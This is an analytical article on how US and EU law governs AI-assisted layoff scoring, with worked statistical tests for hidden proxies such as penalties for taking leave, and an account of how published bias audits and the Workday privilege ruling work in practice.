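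The text of the regulations doesn't require anti-bias testing, although Waddell and colleagues list it as a requirement. Instead, it makes testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with the test's quality, age and results and the employer's response to them. A two-year-old test of a hiring tool would be weak evidence about a layoff score. An employer that tested the score, found that it selected half the workers who had taken leave for layoff, and used it anyway would have created evidence against itself.

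Employers must keep personnel records for four years, up from two. These include an automated system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for that employer. If a manager uses an AI assistant, the records should include the staff list the manager pasted in and the ranking that came back, and it is prudent to keep the prompt as well. An employer whose managers use personal ChatGPT accounts will struggle to comply. The regulations also treat a company that carries out an employer's functions on its behalf as an employer, so a vendor that runs the selection could be liable too.

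California's privacy regulator has separate rules, which apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover termination, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager can therefore take a layoff decision outside these rules by checking a ranked list in this way, but not by approving it unread.

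An employer covered by the rules must tell workers beforehand how it will use the system and explain on request how the system reached its result. It must assess the privacy risks, and it must let workers opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses. These are mainly for-profit companies that have more than about $26 million in annual revenue or trade heavily in personal data. The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce the rules, and workers can't sue under them.

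### Illinois, New York City and Connecticut

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, covers discharge, among other decisions. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected status. It also requires employers to tell employees that they use AI for such decisions. *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers* (Argento, Gordon and Wang, 2026) describes the Illinois provisions as requiring only notice, which leaves out the bans on discriminatory AI and zip code proxies.

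Because the amendment uses the word "effect", workers don't have to prove a motive. The amendment doesn't say whether an employer can defend a discriminatory effect as a business necessity, and courts will probably have to settle that. The amendment covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, so it doesn't cover a spreadsheet with weights chosen by a person, though the rest of the Act still applies. Workers have two years to file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and can then go to court.

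Since 2025, the Illinois Act has also protected family responsibilities, meaning personal care that a worker gives a relative. A father who took leave to look after a sick child may have a claim under the Act that he lacks under Title VII. But the Act lets employers keep reasonable rules on attendance and productivity, so he would have to show that the score went beyond those rules.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that screen candidates for employment or employees for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before its use, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. A layoff is neither hiring nor promotion, but the law could still apply when an employer closes a department and makes the staff apply for the remaining jobs, because the tool would then be screening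 applicants. The audit compares results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so it wouldn't show a penalty for disability or age.

Connecticut has a rule specifically for mass layoffs. Since 1 October 2026, employers there have had to disclose in their WARN Act notices whether the layoffs involved AI, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). "Involved" could mean that AI replaced the workers, selected them for layoff, or both. Either way, employers give this notice after they have chosen whom to lay off.

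### Colorado's law on notice and review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". It doesn't mention layoffs, and an employer could argue that a layoff ends such a relationship rather than creating one. Argento and colleagues read the provision as covering internal and external hiring and don't discuss terminations.

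The law is better read as covering layoffs. It protects employees as well as applicants, and its definition of an adverse outcome includes a decision that "terminates" someone's access to an opportunity. It would also be odd to protect a worker who is denied a promotion but not one who is laid off.

The software must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning are exempt. General chatbots are exempt only if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A manager who asks ChatGPT to rank a team for layoff intends it for such a decision, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply.

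An employer must give notice before it uses a covered tool. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The worker can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data behind the result. The worker can also ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

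The right to correction does little for someone whose score fell because of leave. The customer support worker who resolved 160 requests in the four weeks after a leave has an accurate record. The problem is comparing that total with a colleague's 520, and the law expressly doesn't require employers to correct scores. If the software counted a blank rating as zero, however, the worker could argue that the zero is inaccurate data.

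Human review is more useful. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the underlying evidence and not default to the system's output. A reviewer who read the support worker's file properly would notice a normal pace of 40 requests a week. But the employer only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Argento and colleagues suggest that an employer could reasonably refuse if a parallel human process would make the tool not worth its cost. If courts accept that, an employer that uses software to save money could refuse to check the results because checking would cancel the savings.

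Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the employer first gets 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Workers can still sue under Colorado's separate anti-discrimination law, and complying with the notice rules is not a defence to that claim. The automated-decision law also voids most contract terms that make an employer or vendor pay for the other's discrimination.

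The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date and published an interim draft on 6 October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least another twelve months. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw considered this too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

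### Europe's limit on automated decisions

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a layoff clearly does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An employee's consent is a weak basis because refusing the employer may feel risky. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene.

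European data protection authorities advised that a manager's token approval of a layoff list doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The word "solely" alone seems to let an employer avoid the rule by having a manager sign the list. Boran later observed of Meta's layoffs, in *When does human approval become merely decorative*, that even signing a form unread is technically a human decision.

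The EU Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind their credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights used to calculate it secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

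The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it claimed it hadn't made a decision.

A vendor that scores staff for a layoff is in a similar position to SCHUFA. The score probably counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the employer lays off nearly everyone the vendor ranks lowest, but probably not if managers replace a third of the names after reading the files. The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply when the employer runs the model itself, because one company then holds both the score and the explanation. Courts would then have to ask whether managers genuinely reviewed the list, and how often they changed it would again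 matter.

A worker can also ask the employer how the system works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. Workers can complain to a data protection authority, but they can also sue for compensation themselves, including for distress, whereas under Colorado's new law they depend on a regulator.

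### The AI Act and the manager's signature

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, which means they are legal but carry extra duties. These uses include AI intended for decisions on promotion or termination at work, and AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the National Law Review gives the new start date for employment systems as 2 December 2027.

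The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, counts redundancy as termination. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement can't change that purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by requiring a manager's approval.

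The Act exempts some listed systems, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. Under the draft, a system that recommends an outcome or evaluates the case does not count as preparatory. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt, and profiling includes analysing someone's performance at work from their personal data. Layoff scoring nearly always involves this, so it will rarely be exempt. A tool that only reminds a manager when a fixed-term contract ends can still be exempt.

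The duties depend on the company's role. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must manage its risks, check its data for bias and document how it works. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and inform workers and their representatives before using it. Workers can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

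OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a layoff tool, so ChatGPT isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act merely because a manager could misuse it. But anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. An employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank staff for redundancy could therefore take on a provider's heavier duties, probably without realising it. A spreadsheet that only applies weights a person chose is generally not an AI system under the Act.

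The July amendment also removed an obstacle to testing for bias. The GDPR restricts the use of health and ethnicity data, and an employer may need health data to check whether a score penalises disabled workers. The amended Act extends to employers a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The GDPR does not restrict sex and age data in the same way, so employers could already compare layoff rates by those traits.

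### A duty to prevent or a duty to notify?

Colorado has passed a law of each kind. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to take steps to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess the impact of their AI tools, review the tools every year and report discriminatory results to the attorney general. The 2026 law removed all of these duties, according to Argento and colleagues.

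The first law never took effect. Employers had objected to its cost, and its start date had been postponed from February to June 2026. On 9 April xAI sued, arguing that designing and training an AI model is protected speech. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates equal protection (Proskauer, 2026). Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, with the state attorney general's agreement. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

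Supporters of the change can point out that discrimination was already illegal in Colorado, and that the first law would have required assessments even from employers whose tools did no harm. Workers also learn from a notice that software was involved and what the tool is called, which are the facts they most often lack. That information greatly helps a worker who has to identify the practice that caused a disparity. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider a severance offer in a group layoff, so Colorado's 30-day notice should arrive before they have to decide whether to waive their claims.

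A duty to notify is also harder to challenge as a disguised racial quota. This advantage is smaller than it might seem for layoff scores, because the equal-protection argument is weakest for age and disability. Colorado could have kept a duty to prevent age and disability discrimination.

Colorado's new law no longer includes the one duty that concerned whether outcomes were discriminatory. Its duties do depend on how a tool affects a decision, and in that sense PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is right that the law shifts focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

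There is a strong case for a duty to prevent discrimination when a score penalises leave, because no single worker can see the pattern. In the 1,000-worker example, a laid-off leave-taker would learn that the company had used output records, and those records would be correct. Only the company could see that the score had removed 48% of leave-takers and 6% of everyone else. It could check for this before telling anyone they were laid off, and fix it by dividing output by weeks worked.

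Reviewing cases afterwards works poorly because a layoff has a target number of job cuts. If reviewers reinstated the 38 leave-takers who would have survived a ranking by weekly pace, the company would have to keep 38 more people than planned or dismiss 38 others who thought they were safe. Knowing this, reviewers might be reluctant to reverse any decisions.

Notices also become less useful when they are too common. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on AI in employment decisions, including termination, partly because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. The legislature passed another bill, SB 947, on 31 August 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the bill would bar employers from relying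 solely on automated systems to fire workers and require human verification when such systems assist. That would stop fully automated layoffs, but verification could miss proxy discrimination, because a conscientious manager who checked a yearly total would still find it accurate.

For layoff scores, a duty to prevent discrimination seems the better design, provided it requires employers to test the actual layoff list rather than just run a general compliance programme. Notice is a useful addition that takes little effort. California's civil rights regulations come fairly close to this by giving weight to testing without prescribing its form. Their main weakness is that nobody outside the company looks at the test until a worker complains.

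## How can a layoff list be tested for proxies before it is used?

An employer can test a draft layoff list by comparing how often it selects people from different groups of staff, then tracing any gap to the criterion that caused it. This comparison, called an adverse impact analysis, can be done with a staff file and a spreadsheet. It is most useful after managers have edited the list and before the employer announces the layoffs.

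### Choosing whom to compare

The analyst first identifies everyone who could have been on the list, usually the decisional unit, and compares results only within that pool. A pool that is too wide can create a gap between groups or hide one.

Suppose a company cuts 20% of a 200-person support department that has 160 women, and 5% of a 300-person engineering department that has 60 women. If each department lays off men and women at the same rate, support loses 32 women and 8 men, and engineering loses 3 women and 12 men. Across both departments, 16% of the women and 7% of the men lose their jobs. The gap comes from the decision to cut support more deeply, not from either department's ranking, and the company would have to justify that decision separately.

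Pooling results across positions can also hide adverse impact, as hiring data show. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all scored by software from one vendor, pymetrics. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's earlier analysis had also pooled the results and found no cause for concern. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

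### Computing the rates and testing them

In the 1,000-worker example, the ranking by yearly output selects 53 of 400 women (13.25%) and 47 of 600 men (7.8%) for layoff. The gap looks much smaller when comparing retention rates than when comparing termination rates. Women's retention rate is 0.94 times men's (86.75% versus 92.2%), while their termination rate is 1.7 times men's.

The four-fifths rule compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome, which in a layoff is staying, so the list passes easily. But almost any list passes when the cut is small, because nearly everyone stays. In this company the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if at least 87 of the 100 people laid off were women. The rule was designed for hiring and promotion, where employers often select a minority of candidates, and it is poorly suited to a 10% layoff.

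A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap this large if the company had drawn the 100 names at random. The usual version is

*z* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the termination rates of the two groups, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their sizes, and *p* is the termination rate for everyone. The bottom line is the standard deviation, roughly the size of gap that chance typically produces. For the example,

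*z* = (0.1325 − 0.0783) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/400 + 1/600)) = 0.0542 / 0.0194 ≈ 2.8

Chance would produce a gap of at least 2.8 standard deviations, in either direction, in about one layoff in 200. Analysts usually treat a gap above 1.96 as significant, and chance would produce one that large in about one layoff in 20. The Supreme Court referred to "two or three standard deviations" in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977).

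The result depends on the number of people. In a department a tenth the size, with 40 women and 60 men, the same rates give a gap of only 0.9 standard deviations. Chance alone would put five or more women on a list of ten more than a third of the time, so a test by sex could not distinguish a harmful formula from a harmless one. At a company of 100,000, even a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant, at 2.6 standard deviations. It therefore makes sense to look at both the size of the gap and its significance.

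Running many tests creates false alarms. An analyst who compares workers by sex, several racial groups, several age cutoffs and leave status in each of ten departments may run more than a hundred tests, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In the hiring study, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants before such a correction and 10.6% after it.

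### What a test by sex leaves out

The table applies the same arithmetic to leave.

| Comparison | Termination rates | Retention ratio | Termination ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, 1,000 staff | 13% and 8% | 0.94 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Women and men, 100 staff | 13% and 8% | 0.94 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Leave-takers and others, 1,000 staff | 48% and 6% | 0.55 | 8.3 | 13.4 |
| Leave-takers and others, 100 staff | 48% and 6% | 0.55 | 8.3 | 4.2 |

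The test by sex is weak because it mixes the people the formula hurt with a much larger number it didn't hurt. In the example, 17.5% of the women and 5% of the men took leave, a difference of 12.5 points. Multiplying that difference by the 42-point gap between leave-takers and everyone else gives about 5 points, which is the whole gap between women and men.

An employer that has leave records should therefore compare leave-takers with everyone else, even though "leave-taker" isn't a group under Title VII. The comparison also works in small departments, but with only ten leave-takers the formula above is unreliable, and an exact count of the possible layoff lists is better. If ten of 100 people took leave and five of them are among the ten laid off, chance alone would select five or more leave-takers less than once in a thousand layoffs.

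### Finding the criterion responsible

Once a gap appears, the analyst can look for its cause by rerunning the ranking without one criterion at a time, as a worker's expert would. The example has only one criterion, the yearly total, and replacing it with weekly pace closes the gap.

Because leave can lower a worker's scores on several criteria at once, the analyst should also remove related criteria together and rank the staff by each criterion alone. If one criterion alone puts half the leave-takers in the bottom tenth, it is a problem, even if removing it from the full formula changes little.

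If an AI assistant did the ranking, the analyst can delete one kind of information from the files, such as activity logs, and have the assistant rank the workers again. This test is cruder and needs many runs on each version of the files.

### Can the inputs reveal who took leave?

Another kind of test starts with the data instead of the list. It measures how well the inputs to a score identify people who took leave, and it can be run before anyone has chosen a formula.

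The simplest version of the test picks at random one worker who took leave and one colleague who didn't, and guesses that the one with the lower yearly total took the leave. In the example, this guess is right 89% of the time. The same guess based on weekly pace is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If the pair were a randomly chosen woman and man, guessing that the one with the lower yearly total is the woman would be right only 55% of the time, so an analyst who checked yearly output only as a proxy for sex would probably clear it.

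To test several inputs together, the analyst can train a model to predict from them who has taken leave, then check its predictions on staff who weren't in the training data. This catches traits that the inputs reveal only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender.

As with husbands in the census data, an average can miss a small group that an input identifies perfectly. Suppose ten of the 100 leave-takers were away for the whole last quarter and are the only staff who didn't log in during it. The company-wide correlation between having no logins and having taken leave is only 0.3, which many employers would accept. But everyone with no logins was on leave, and a trained model can use the missing logins to pick out exactly those ten people.

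Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such pockets. It divides the values of an input into ranges, finds the range with the highest share of the protected group, and flags the input if that share reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on how common the group is:

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of all staff, and *B* is the limit the employer chooses for how many times likelier a group member can be than a non-member to fall in the range. A single threshold for the group's share of a range would not work for every group. If an employer flagged only ranges in which at least 95% of people belonged to the group, *B* would be 19 for a group that makes up half the staff and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

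In the example, leave-takers are 10% of staff but 48% of the tenth with the lowest output. If the employer sets *B* at 3, the threshold is 25% and the test flags yearly output. If it sets *B* at 10, the threshold is 53% and yearly output passes. The actual strength of evidence is 8.3, the same as the termination ratio in the table, because the lowest tenth is the layoff list.

Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to the organisation and suggests using inputs that everyone already accepts to guide it. That is sensible, but an employer that chooses *B* after seeing the results can clear any input it likes. The size of the ranges also matters, because if each range holds one person, some range will always consist entirely of leave-takers. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, tried the method on invented and public data, so nobody has yet shown how it performs on staff records.

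These tests measure whether an input could act as a proxy, which Tschantz calls capacity, not whether the score uses it as one. A flagged input is therefore a reason to check the score rather than to delete the input.

### Scoring each person as if they had not been away

The most direct test is to change one fact about a person and score them again. For an employee in the example who took leave, the analyst divides their output by the 40 weeks they worked and multiplies by 52. Someone with a total of 75.4 is on the layoff list, but the same pace over a full year gives 98, which is about the middle of the company. The analyst repeats this for everyone who took leave and marks the people whose layoff result changes.

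The rest of the record has to change too, including blank ratings, login gaps, counts of active service and notes about who covered the accounts. Otherwise the absence may still affect the output of a trained model or an AI assistant.

An AI assistant's rankings vary from run to run, so a single comparison proves little. A reasonable test is to rank the original files 20 times and the corrected files 20 times, then count how often each person is selected for layoff. If someone is selected nine times with the leave in the file and twice without it, the leave probably made their selection more likely.

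Analysts also have to decide how large a change in score deserves a manager's attention, so that reviewers catch the harm without being overwhelmed by cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested this kind of check on individual hiring decisions and found that a threshold tuned on one set of data transferred poorly to another. It recommends setting the threshold on a labelled sample for each use, which would be hard for an employer that lays people off once every five years. In a layoff, though, the natural threshold is whether the change moves the person across the cutoff.

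The method assumes that the person would have kept up the same pace, which nobody can check. It also adjusts only the things that someone thought to change. If a customer left while the worker was away, that loss may still count against the worker, and no column records the reason.

### Missing data on disability

An employer that doesn't know which workers are disabled can't compare their layoff rate with everyone else's, and using medical leave as a substitute can hide a real gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are disabled, and the employer uses a keystroke-based score to lay off 30% of them and 8% of everyone else. Eighty workers took medical leave, half of them disabled, and leave itself has no effect on the score. The layoff rates would be about 19% for workers who took leave and 9% for those who didn't, so a gap of 22 points would look like one of 10. The substitute can also mislead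 in the other direction. If the score penalises only leave, an analyst may wrongly conclude that it penalises disability.

Lenders have the same problem with race, which they often guess from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that audits based on such guesses can mask real gaps or produce false ones, depending on how errors in the guesses relate to other facts about the person. It concludes that these audits are useful for diagnosis but can't measure discrimination definitively.

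To find proxies for disability, reviewing the layoff criteria is probably more useful than any statistical test. For each criterion, a reviewer can ask which impairments would lower a worker's score without lowering the quality of their work. Hours logged in, for example, can understate the work of someone who works in short bursts because of pain. This check needs no data about anyone's health, and it suits the ADA's protection of individuals.

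### What published audits show

Employers don't publish tests of their layoff lists. The best evidence on how audits work in practice comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring and promotion tools.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law also requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

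Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios, the figures that the four-fifths rule applies to, were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers publish favourable audits and withhold the others. Auditors supported this in separate interviews, saying that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to do this, since the city's fines are small compared with the cost of a discrimination suit that uses the audit as evidence.

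In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, a less favorable result than the earlier study's. Part of the difference comes from the unit counted, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put the audit in the 53%. All of the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone.

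Many of the audits were weak evidence either way. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. If all of these applicants in an audit belonged to one group, the true values of 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Even if they were divided among groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% could be. Some auditors used invented data, and one generated the scores with a random-number function. The law also lets employers pool their results with those of others that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

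Under the law, auditors of tools that give scores compare the share of each group above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for a company that carries out such audits, argued in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. The omission matters more for layoffs, because a penalty that moves someone from just below the median to the very bottom doesn't change the comparison but can decide who is laid off.

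An auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell auditing software, want this rule removed (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). In a company of 1,000, a similar rule would let an auditor leave out the staff on pregnancy leave if there were fewer than 20 of them. They also point out that auditors depend on data supplied by the company they audit, and that an audit of the tool doesn't cover what people do with its output afterwards. An employer should therefore test both the score and the final list.

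The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department.

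The city accepted most of the recommendations. But *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints or to study why it receives so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of the bias audits the law requires.

A vendor's certificate under such a law is therefore little help to an employer planning a layoff. The study of pymetrics is a better model because outside researchers had the individual records and the vendor had no right to veto what they published.

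### The ruling that kept Workday's bias tests confidential

Testing a layoff list may reveal a problem, so the employer will want to know whether workers can later see the results. A May 2026 ruling suggests they often can't if lawyers ran the test.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates. They asked for the company's bias-testing data, code and results. Workday refused, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made between lawyers and clients to get legal advice. The applicants argued that privilege covers what people tell their lawyers, not the underlying facts, and that engineers had written the code.

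Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that the tests had "probative value" for the applicants' case but ruled that they were privileged, Favro reports in *AI Governance*. She was persuaded because Workday's "attorneys curated the data", the purpose was legal advice and not business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator, according to the order as quoted by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The other side can still obtain the raw records, because they don't reveal a lawyer's thinking in the way that the choice of what to test and how to compare it can.

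The applicants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Judge Beeler disagreed, because mentioning that tests exist is not the same as using their results in court. On 24 June the district judge, Rita Lin, left the ruling in place, but it doesn't bind other judges. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a note by a firm that defends employers, a company puts the privilege at risk if it argues in court that its tests found no bias.

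Privilege also depends on who runs the test and why. A manager who pastes a layoff list into a chatbot and asks whether it discriminates probably won't be protected. Favro describes a 2026 criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, in which a court refused to protect 31 documents that the defendant had made with a consumer version of Claude. Tests that an employer runs for routine compliance, or to meet a law like New York's, are also unlikely to be privileged.

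Soon after the ruling, the law firm Butzel advised employers planning layoffs to run an adverse impact analysis on their criteria, "ideally under privilege". Ogletree, another law firm that advises employers, expects such confidential analysis to become more valuable as the EEOC withdraws its guidance on selection methods.

The argument for keeping test results confidential is that employers may otherwise not test at all. An employer that expects a plaintiff to use its worst result in court is better off not knowing that result, and New York's experience suggests that employers think this way. A confidential test lets the company find the 38 leave-takers who would keep their jobs in a ranking by pace and take them off the list before anyone is harmed. That correction would help those workers more than evidence in a lawsuit two years later.

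One objection is that the employer doesn't have to make the correction. It can run the test, see that the list would lay off half the workers who took leave, and go ahead. Workers who sue would then have trouble proving that the employer knew, which matters if they must show that it intended to discriminate or refused a fairer method. Companies can also tell the public that they test for bias without saying what they found.

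Keeping the tests secret harms workers less in a layoff than it harmed the applicants in the Workday case. Judge Beeler also ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over the applicant data, which its customers hold, so the applicants had neither the tests nor an easy way to repeat them. In a layoff, the employer has to produce facts such as its staff records, leave dates and layoff list. If it also kept the scores and the inputs, a competent statistician can rerun the comparisons above in a day or two. If a vendor holds the model, or a manager's chatbot session is gone, the workers are closer to where the Workday applicants were.

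The privilege seems defensible for a test of one list before a layoff, as long as the employer must preserve what went into the list. It is much harder to defend for a vendor's general tests of a product that hundreds of employers use, since those employers may never see the results.

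## How should a score treat time away from work?

Once a test shows that a score penalises leave, the employer has to choose how to fix it. It can divide output by the weeks each person worked, replace the weeks of absence with earlier weeks at work, reuse the last full rating, fill the gap with a notional score, or drop the measure. These methods put different people on the layoff list, and European courts have ruled on several of them.

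### Output per week worked

Dividing by weeks worked corrects the biggest error. In the 1,000-worker example, it reduced the number of leave-takers laid off from 48 to ten. But that result assumed that output measures a person's pace exactly, when some output depends on luck, such as an easy run of customers or a contract that closes in December instead of January. Good and bad luck cancel out less over a few months than over a full year, so people with shorter records are more likely to have very high or very low scores. Because a layoff takes the people with the lowest scores, leave-takers can still be laid off more often than equally productive colleagues.

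Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 staff were away for 26 weeks and that they work at the same pace as everyone else on average. Yearly output has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 15² = 225. Of those 225 points, 125 come from lasting differences in pace and 100 from chance. Scaling half a year's output up to a full year doubles the chance part, so the variance for leave-takers is

125 + 100 × 52/26 = 325

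and their standard deviation is 18. If the company again cuts 100 people, the cutoff *t* solves

900 × Φ((*t* − 100) / 15) + 100 × Φ((*t* − 100) / 18) = 100

which gives about 80.4. About 14% of the leave-takers fall below it, compared with 9.6% of the others. Roughly four people lose their jobs only because the company had less evidence about them, and nobody can say which four.

The gap is small for twelve weeks of leave, at 11.3% against 9.9%, but much larger when the score covers a short period. If the company ranked staff on their last 13 weeks, someone who had worked only four of them would have about a 22% chance of falling below a cutoff that removed 10% of their colleagues.

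An analyst can use weekly records to estimate how much of the variance is due to chance. For each person who worked all year, the analyst scales the output of the odd weeks and the output of the even weeks up to a full year, then subtracts one from the other. The variance of those differences, divided by four, is the part due to chance. This method misses luck that lasts all year, such as a poor sales territory, which looks the same in the records as a slow pace.

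The usual statistical remedy is to move every score towards the average, and to move it further when the record is shorter:

estimated pace = 100 + *w* × (measured pace − 100), where *w* = 125 / (125 + chance variance)

The weight *w* is 0.56 for a full year of work and 0.38 for half a year, so a measured pace of 75 becomes 86 for someone who worked all year and 90 for someone who was away for six months. These are the best available estimates for each person, but using them reverses the gap, because about 6.5% of the leave-takers would lose their jobs, compared with 10.4% of the others. The employer would also have to tell a full-year worker that a colleague with the same measured pace stayed because the company knew less about that colleague.

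Measuring output per week worked doesn't help someone whose illness also slows their work on the days they are there. In *DW v Nobel Plastiques Ibérica SA* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the dismissal of a Spanish factory worker on criteria that included productivity and absenteeism. Her productivity was below 60% and her absence rate almost 70%, partly because of tennis elbow caused by the job, according to L&E Global's *occupational illness can be seen as a disability* (2019). Prorating would have corrected for her absences but not for her low productivity. Whether such criteria discriminate against a disabled worker depends on whether the employer provided reasonable accommodation before applying them, according to the title of a case note, *Dismissal of Disabled Employee not Discriminatory if Reasonable Accommodation Is Provided* (2020).

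### Replacing the absence with earlier weeks

The employer can instead score each person on the same number of weeks at work, going further back for those who took leave. For the customer support worker who returned four weeks ago, a 13-week score would combine those four weeks with the nine before the leave. The worker's score then rests on as much evidence as anyone else's, so luck affects everyone equally. Holland & Hart advise employers to check that people on protected leave had an equal opportunity to build up each measure, and this method comes closest to giving them one.

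The table applies the repairs to the 100 people who were away for 26 weeks, with output as the only criterion.

| How the score treats the absence | Laid off among those away 26 weeks | Laid off among those at work all year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly total, unadjusted | 93% | 1% |
| Output per week worked | 14% | 9.6% |
| Output over each person's last 52 weeks at work | 10% | 10% |
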